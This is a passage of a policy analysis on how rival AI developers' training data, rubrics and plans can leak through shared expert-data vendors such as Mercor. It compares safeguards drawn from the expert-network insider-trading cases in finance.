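*Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова, 4 December), which draws on Forbes, reports that founders of two competitors, micro1 and Scale, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Foody confirmed that Mercor has such clients but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and he denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Roko's Basilisk puts the share at about 2% for the second quarter. The share may have fallen as Mercor grew, or the two figures may measure different things. The critics would also benefit if American developers left Mercor, since their firms would be natural replacements.

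At June's rate of $2 billion a year, even 1% would be $20 million, enough for 10,000 tasks at the $2,000 that Mercor charges for legal work. In September Mercor reported that training on 1,928 tasks had raised the score of one of Alibaba's Qwen models from 16.11% to 27.29% on a separate set of 480 tasks. Mercor didn't say that Alibaba had bought those tasks, but the result gives some idea of what a buyer might get.

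Mercor can sell Alibaba environments it owns without leaking anything, but what it learned while working for other clients still puts them at risk. If Mercor's staff spend a year learning which environments OpenAI accepts and why it rejects the others, the environments they build for Alibaba will probably be better, even if they reuse no tasks. The engineer with two clients poses the same problem, but a vendor can apply the lesson to thousands of tasks. ChinaTalk also notes that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, which could be legitimate or a breach of contract, depending on who owns the original.

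The public debate has focused on China, but the same thing can happen between American companies, though members of Congress are unlikely to complain about it. Anthropic might lose as much if a shared vendor used what it learned working for Anthropic to improve OpenAI's training data.

### Did the turn to experts cause any of this?

No check on individual experts would have stopped the Mercor breach, because the intruder got in through a compromised software library. Expert work doesn't seem to have attracted the attack either. TeamPCP's malware reached thousands of organisations more or less indiscriminately, and the thieves probably discovered what Mercor had only after they got in.

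Expert work made Mercor's files more valuable to steal, because a rubric, unlike a ranking, is useful on its own. Vetting also added to what was stolen, because Mercor had collected interview recordings and identity documents that an ordinary crowd platform would have had less reason to keep.

The amount of harm from several rivals using the same vendor is less obvious. Suppose three developers each keep all their material with a vendor that has a 2.5% chance of a breach. The table compares using separate vendors, whose breaches are independent, with sharing one.

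| | Three separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given developer loses its material | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance that at least one developer does | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Chance that all three do | About 1 in 64,000 | 2.5% |

Sharing a vendor doesn't change each developer's expected loss, and it makes a breach somewhere in the industry less likely. But a breach at a shared vendor hurts all three developers at once, and the thief can compare their methods, which may be worth more than the three sets of files separately. The chance of a breach may also rise above 2.5%, since a thief who knows that a vendor works for all the leading developers has more reason to try.

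Developers can spread their own work across several vendors instead. With four equal vendors, a breach at one exposes only a quarter of the files. But each vendor probably learns the developer's main priorities, and the chance that at least one of the four has a breach is 9.6%. Spreading the work therefore protects files better than it protects the developer's plans. The 9.6% figure also assumes that breaches are independent, but the LiteLLM attack shows that one poisoned library can affect many vendors on the same day.

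Rival labs shared crowd platforms in much the same way. Scale served Google, OpenAI and Meta while it still relied mainly on low-paid generalists. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, describes similar ties at Appen, an older crowdwork firm. Mercor entered the business partly because Scale asked it for a thousand coders, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry. Foody then decided to bypass Scale and work with the labs directly. So vendors already held the secrets of rival labs before experts took over much of the work. The business may even be less concentrated now that Google and OpenAI have left Scale and at least half a dozen vendors compete for expert projects. The bigger change is in the value of what each vendor knows and holds.

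Mercor's main defence is that many clients keep the work on their own systems, so a breach at Mercor can't reach it. In the formula for vendor loss, this reduces h, the share of the project on the vendor's systems. If h were 20%, for example, a 2.5% chance of a breach would mean an expected loss of 0.5% of V instead of 2.5%. But Mercor doesn't say how many clients work this way.

Keeping the files elsewhere also doesn't protect the conversations about them, which mostly take place on Slack accounts that Mercor manages. The thieves seem to have taken some of those conversations. A client might therefore keep every rubric on its own servers and still reveal its priorities to the thieves, if a project lead had explained them to the team in a Slack message.

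## Which safeguards suit an expert workforce?

Investors have dealt with a similar problem for longer than AI developers have. They buy advice through expert networks, firms that arrange calls between fund managers and specialists such as cardiologists or supply-chain managers. The largest, Gerson Lehrman Group (GLG), had more than 300,000 experts in 2012 at a median rate of $350 to $400 an hour, according to *Expert Networks and Insider Trading* (2013). GLG's experts were independent contractors, like most people who train AI models. An investor hopes to learn something that other investors don't know yet, and the expert may have promised an employer or client to keep that information secret.

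### Experts who sold secrets to investors

Sidney Gilman, a neurologist, chaired the safety committee for a trial of an Alzheimer's drug that Elan and Wyeth were developing. He also advised clients through an expert network at $1,000 an hour, including Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund firm CR Intrinsic. According to the SEC (2012), the US securities regulator, the two men timed their calls around the committee's meetings, and Gilman passed on safety data. In July 2008, about two weeks before the detailed results came out, he told Martoma they were bad. CR Intrinsic and an affiliate sold more than $960 million of Elan and Wyeth shares in just over a week, making about $82 million in profits and avoiding about $194 million in losses.

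Gilman earned nearly $108,000 from 59 consultations with the two firms, 42 of them with Martoma, according to Integrity Research, which follows the investment research business. The funds therefore gained about $2,500 for every dollar he earned. He would presumably have passed a background check, and he had an eminent career to lose. Money may not have been his main motive, since he came to see Martoma as a friend and pupil, according to the SEC's complaint.

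Gilman avoided prosecution by cooperating and agreed to pay back more than $234,000. A jury convicted Martoma in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. CR Intrinsic paid more than twice what the funds had gained, according to the SEC's *CR Intrinsic Agrees to Pay More than $600 Million in Largest-Ever Settlement* (2013).

According to press reports, GLG was the network that arranged the calls. GLG forbade its experts to disclose confidential information, and it paid them even for calls they cut short to avoid doing so. If GLG already paid for such calls in 2008, Gilman could have ended a call with Martoma without losing any money.

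At Primary Global Research, a smaller network, some staff took part in the leaks. The SEC (2012) charged ten of the network's consultants, employees and clients, along with one investment firm, over trades that made more than $30 million. Technology workers moonlighting as consultants had passed on confidential information about companies such as AMD and Western Digital. James Fleishman, a vice-president of sales, arranged calls knowing that clients would hear confidential information, and went to prison for 30 months. Winifred Jiau, a contractor at Nvidia, received $10,000 a month to talk to two clients and was sentenced to four years.

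The government needed help from insiders to build these cases. Integrity Research reports that Karl Motey, an analyst who had agreed to cooperate, signed up as a client of Primary Global and made more than 60 calls to collect evidence.

### What investment firms changed

Lawyers responded with lists of controls. One of the more detailed comes from Neus, in *Proactive Insider Trading Compliance Procedures After Salman*. Neus, a former general counsel to several investment firms, recommends that:

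- experts prove that their employers have approved the paid consulting
- the firm's staff avoid anyone who has worked for, directed or advised a public company in the past six months
- a compliance officer sometimes join calls unannounced
- after five calls with the same expert in 12 months, staff get approval for each further call, with the reasons on record

These rules would have made it much harder for Martoma to consult Gilman. Elan paid Gilman as a consultant in 2007 and 2008, so the six-month rule would have barred the calls. If CR Intrinsic had waived that rule, Martoma would still have needed approval for at least 27 of his 42 calls, because only five a year were allowed without it.

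Bloomberg Law's *Trends in Insider Trading Investigations Part II* similarly suggests excluding experts who currently work for any company under research, with a "cooling off" period for those who have left. McDermott's *Expert Networks* reports an SEC official's suggestion that firms approve every conversation in advance and monitor some of them. Neus also recommends checking each month's most profitable trades against the record of expert calls.

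Since 2011, Massachusetts has required investment advisers to get a signed certificate for the experts they consult. The certificate lists the expert's confidentiality duties and promises that the expert won't break them, as National Law Review explains. Hedge Fund Law Report thought the rule duplicated what firms already did and was unlikely to stop the conduct that had prompted it. The rule also doesn't cover advisers under the SEC's authority, according to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Matching or Expert Network Services Regulation*, so it misses many of the largest funds.

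### Did the controls work?

The evidence is thin, and the best of it concerns prosecutions. When people trade on advance knowledge of a takeover, the target's share price tends to rise before the announcement. *Impact of the Galleon Case on Informed Trading Before Merger Announcements* (Chira and Madura, 2013) compared this rise before and after October 2009, when the US government charged Raj Rajaratnam, founder of the hedge fund Galleon, with insider trading. The rise averaged 5.12% before the charges and was smaller in the 26 months after them. Fear of prosecution probably discouraged some people, though markets were also recovering from a financial crisis. We can't tell from this result whether monitored calls or waiting periods made any difference.

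Expert calls still seem to give investors an advantage. *Expert Network Calls* (Cao, Green and colleagues, 2022) found that after a high volume of calls about a company, hedge funds tended to sell its shares and the company tended to do badly. The paper concludes that experts help investors understand complicated bad news, which is legal. But leaks would produce the same pattern, so the number of calls can't show which explanation is right.

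Firms may also relax once the danger seems to have passed. In 2022 the SEC warned about weak controls on inside information. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Flags Deficiencies in Investment Adviser MNPI Compliance Practices* lists logging of expert calls among the areas regulators would examine. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that firms had reduced their efforts as the SEC paid less attention to expert networks.

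Controls on calls are also easy to get around. Yves Benhamou, a French doctor who advised on a hepatitis C drug trial, reportedly met a fund manager through expert networks but told him about the trial's problems privately, so monitoring the networks' calls would not have caught the leak.

*Expert Networks and Insider Trading* credits GLG's compliance programme and contracts for the fact that the SEC didn't charge the firm. In those contracts, experts declare that they are not GLG's agents and release it from legal claims. Evidently, neither the programme nor the contracts stopped Gilman. A data vendor's long conduct policy could likewise protect the vendor in court while doing little to reduce p, the chance that an expert leaks. A developer choosing a vendor would learn more by asking which of the vendor's rules would have stopped a particular leak.

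### What carries over to AI work

Insider trading is easier to trace than a leaked rubric. A trial result moves the share price on the day it comes out, so investigators know when the secret was valuable and can look up who traded just before. A leaked rubric might make a rival's model slightly better at contract law six months later, but the rival's own experts would have improved the model too, and there is no equivalent of trading records to show who trained on what.

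This weakens what seems to be the most important incentive in finance, the buyer's fear of punishment. Hedge funds police their own experts because a fund that receives a secret can lose hundreds of millions of dollars. Even so, a fund that stood to gain $276 million and faced a $600 million settlement would still have expected a profit if it put its risk of getting caught below 46%, leaving aside prison and the loss of its clients. A developer that receives a stolen rubric probably faces a much lower risk of getting caught than 46%.

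Waiting periods also suit finance better than AI data work. Public companies report their results every three months, so most financial secrets are out within half a year. A list of a model's failures goes out of date about as fast, but skill at writing rubrics lasts longer. Six months off would cost a contractor who works 20 hours a week at $50 an hour about $26,000, and a developer in California generally can't impose the wait by contract. A hedge fund avoids this difficulty by choosing not to call certain people. A developer could choose not to hire its rivals' recent contractors, but it would be turning away the most experienced applicants to protect those rivals' secrets. If rival developers agreed on such a rule, they would risk an antitrust case like the one in 2010, when the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies drop agreements not to recruit each other's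 staff.

Requiring employer approval works well for experts with day jobs at a bank or a legal publisher, because the employer can identify conflicts that the vendor would miss. However, people who hide their side jobs from their employers won't apply.

Monitoring is harder to transfer. A compliance officer can listen to an hour-long call, but a data project may last months, and screen-monitoring software mainly checks whether contractors are working. The rule about repeated calls may be more useful. It flags relationships that have become unusually close, and a vendor could similarly review any contractor who opens far more of a project than their tasks require.

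### Comparing the options

Safeguards designed for AI work can be compared using the hypothetical project with a hundred experts. Direct leaks cost that project 2.5% of its value, V, and the risk of a breach at the vendor costs another 2.5%. Retained knowledge costs 1.5% of V if experts who move to a rival reuse a hundredth of the valuable things they saw (r = 1%), or 15% if they reuse a tenth. The total is 6.5% of V in the first case and 20% in the second.

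| Safeguard and assumed effect | Saving if r = 1% | Saving if r = 10% | Likely cost to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-hosted workspace: the share of files on the vendor's systems (h) falls from 100% to 20% | 2.0% of V | 2.0% of V | Small, if experts keep their usual tools |
| Showing each expert half as much: the share each one sees (s) falls from 5% to 2.5% | 2.0% of V | 8.8% of V | Possibly large |
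| Conflict declarations: the share of experts who go on to a rival (m) falls from 30% to 20% | 0.5% of V | 5.0% of V | Small, apart from a narrower choice of experts |
| Separate teams for rival clients: m falls from 30% to 15% | 0.8% of V | 7.5% of V | Moderate where specialists are scarce |
| Marked documents: the chance that each expert leaks (p) falls from 0.5% to 0.375% | 0.6% of V | 0.6% of V | Small for instructions, larger for rubrics |

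Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures on training-data work, so the assumed effects are guesses. The comparison still shows how much the results depend on r. Moving the files is as good as any other measure in the table if experts reuse little, but what they see and where they go next matter much more if they reuse a lot.

A client-hosted workspace runs on the developer's own platform, so the developer can block downloads and record who opens what, which might reduce p a little as well as h. Mercor's account of the March breach seems to be the only public evidence from a real incident that this arrangement limits the damage. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* points out that a breach at a vendor can still affect customers whose own systems the attackers never touched. Hosting also gives thousands of outsiders, some of whom may be impostors,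 access to the developer's platform. It can slow the work too, and a banker who has to build a spreadsheet in a remote window without the usual add-ins may build a worse one.

For files that stay with the vendor, the developer's leak risk depends on b, the chance of a breach. Mercor says it now audits the outside software it uses, regularly replaces passwords and access keys, and pays independent researchers to attack its systems. Replacing keys is a sensible response to the LiteLLM attack, because a stolen key stops working once the vendor replaces it. These measures don't affect data quality, so a developer has little reason not to demand them.

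Conflict declarations take little effort but depend on information that experts often lack, such as the client's name. The vendor can compare a new client with the expert's earlier ones, but it can't see the expert's projects at other vendors. Developers could help by letting former contractors reveal that they worked for some AI developer until a certain month. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further in its proposal for outside audits of AI companies, which would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Such requirements are realistic for a small profession with long contracts, but much less so for someone who works on a project for two weeks.

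Giving each client a separate team reduces the number of people who work for rivals through the same vendor, but it also divides scarce specialists. If a vendor has 12 specialists in general relativity and three clients who want them, each client gets four people and fewer points of view. The people who run the vendor still know about all three clients.

A vendor's internal barriers could fail if a client who can't get a rival's specialist through one vendor hires the same person through another. Something similar happened in finance. In 2003 ten large investment banks settled allegations that their dealmakers had influenced their research analysts, and regulators made them put the two groups in separate offices. The banks cut back on research, and investors went to expert networks for what the banks no longer gave them.

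Employing experts directly, as xAI does with many of its tutors, removes the vendor and its copy of the files. A developer can also forbid employees to work for a competitor while they are on staff. But employees usually see more than contractors, and they leave too. The former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets was an employee, and so was Eugene Ling, the manager whom Scale accuses of taking documents. Narrow specialists are also expensive to keep. A physicist at $170 an hour costs $6,800 for a week but $340,000 for a year, and most developers don't have enough questions about condensed matter to fill a year. A developer that hired only people it could keep busy would get broader but shallower data.

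Marked documents make a leak easier to trace. The vendor gives each person a slightly different copy of the instructions, for example with "begin" in place of "start". With two versions of each marked phrase, k phrases can distinguish 2^k people, so 13 are enough for the roughly 5,000 workers on Mercor's project for Meta. Two people who compare their copies will find differences in about half the marked phrases and can scramble those. The six or seven phrases that match would still narrow the suspects to about 55 people, and a vendor can easily add more marks.

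Marks are riskier in a rubric, because a small change in wording might change how the automatic grader scores an answer. They are also useless against anyone who rewrites the document or remembers it. Some publishers of AI tests use another kind of mark to prevent accidental training on their files. They put a unique string of characters in every file so that developers can filter the files out of their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, its developer probably trained it on a file containing that string.

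### How much do experts need to know?

Showing experts less is the safeguard most likely to damage the data, because an expert who doesn't know what a task is for can't judge whether it is good. For example, an intensive-care doctor who hasn't seen the grader approve an answer with a hundredfold dosing error may write a rubric that is medically perfect but has no criterion about doses, and so misses the same error again.

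The invented project suggests that a developer should give up little data quality to reduce leak risk. Halving what each expert sees saves 2% of V when r is 1%, so the developer would do better to accept the risk if halving makes the data more than 2% less valuable to it. When r is 10%, the threshold rises to 8.8%. These thresholds assume that the data is worth V to the developer, the same amount it would lose in a complete leak. But a developer can still train on leaked data, so the data is probably worth more to it than V, and a slightly smaller loss of quality would cancel the benefit.

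Vendors can hide some context with almost no harm to the work. Experts don't need the client's name, the size of the order, or the names of other projects. A vendor could also give teams random codes in place of numbered names. Closing a project's archive of approved tasks is a harder decision. It would reduce what each person could leak, but new recruits learn a lot from good examples.

The model's failures are the hardest information to keep from experts, since finding them is often the expert's job. A vendor could hide the model's answer and tell the expert only whether it passed or failed. The expert would then learn much less about how the model goes wrong, but would have to guess why it failed and might make the task harder in some irrelevant way.

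Reviews create the same conflict. If one person writes a task and five others review it, six people have seen it. Using two reviewers instead halves the exposure, but also removes three chances to notice that the rubric rewards a bad answer.

A developer could instead concentrate the context in a few people. Suppose ten of the hundred experts write the guidelines and the model rubrics, and each sees 20% of the project, while the other ninety follow the guidelines and see 1% each. The expected loss from direct leaks falls from 2.5% of V to 1.45%. The developer could afford to vet those ten more thoroughly, or to employ them. It could also keep the most sensitive material in one room. Brundage and colleagues suggest this for audits, with a few members of the audit team reading the material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Many good experts would refuse to travel for that, but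 the developer would need only ten who agreed.

Concentrating the context in a few people leaves fewer who can leak a lot, but makes each of them a more attractive target. Gilman was one of very few people who saw the trial results early, because Elan and Wyeth had chosen him to present them. Dividing a project into small pieces can also fail if a rival talks to many experts. A rival that interviewed thirty contractors about their work in general terms might reconstruct a developer's priorities even if none of them revealed much. Investors defend a similar practice as the "mosaic theory", under which they may legally combine many minor facts into an important conclusion.

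### Should the government help?

Some attackers are too capable for a private company to handle, and data vendors are usually much smaller than the developers they serve. Kannegieter argues that the US government should give vendors security assistance, including intelligence about threats, tests of their systems, and help after an attack. The argument is partly that developers have less reason to pay for the next dataset if thieves can sell the last one for a fraction of what it cost. The National Security Agency already offers security services to defence contractors, and the FBI runs a programme that helps companies assess how exposed they are to foreign spies.

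The kind of help the FBI offers might suit expert work best. Contractors are unlikely to recognise a fake consulting client, but the FBI has seen many and could tell a vendor how to spot them. Such warnings would reduce p in the formula for a threat that background checks mostly miss.

One objection to government help is that taxpayers would be paying to protect the trade secrets of companies worth billions of dollars. Mercor is also an awkward candidate, because Kannegieter justifies the help by competition with China and Mercor sells training data to Chinese developers. Kannegieter acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much valuable training material the thieves took from Mercor, so it is hard to say how much public money the problem deserves. A government that did help could attach conditions, such as the security standards required of defence contractors, because vendors might otherwise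 spend less of their own money on security.

Gekker and colleagues consulted specialists, who ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among ways to improve AI security, and partnerships between government and AI companies sixth. But these proposals mainly concern AI developers, and the security company Irregular, which employs several of the authors, discloses that such partnerships could expand its business.

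Sharing incident reports among vendors might also help against impostors, since someone caught at Handshake with a borrowed identity couldn't simply move on to Turing. But a shared list of suspects is close to a blacklist, and a contractor listed by mistake could lose work across the industry, perhaps without finding out why.

### Reporting to regulators

California and New York require large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of AI models. The laws leave many of the details to the developers. Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report that would include how many employees and contractors have each level of access, how the company vets people in high-risk roles, and how many it has flagged for suspicious behaviour. Developers would send this part to regulators in a confidential annex, because a dishonest insider could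 use a published description of the safeguards to avoid them.

The proposal concerns access to AI models, but a regulator could ask the same questions about training data, including how many contractors can open a whole project and how many of the developer's vendors also serve its rivals. The answers would be useful mainly because outsiders have almost no figures for s or h.

This has several problems. Privacy and employment law may limit what a company can report about people it suspects. Delaney and colleagues also warn that reports achieve little if the regulator lacks the staff to assess them. Thieves could steal a confidential annex from the agency holding it, which may have weaker security than the developer. The laws are also about catastrophes, whereas a leaked rubric for tax advice mostly hurts the company that paid for it. The public has more reason to worry about sabotage. Delaney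 and colleagues mention that an insider could corrupt a model's training environments, and the contractors who build those environments are well placed to do so.

Developers disclose very little about these workers. Meta and OpenAI have made statements about limiting contractors' access to personal details, but these concern users' privacy, not the companies' own secrets. No leading developer seems to publish how many contractors can open its training material, what security it requires of vendors, or how many contractors it has removed for leaking.

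In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic says that "sophisticated insiders" are outside the scope of its current security standard because defending against them would take more investment than it has managed so far. That passage is about protecting AI models, which developers guard much more closely than their rubrics.
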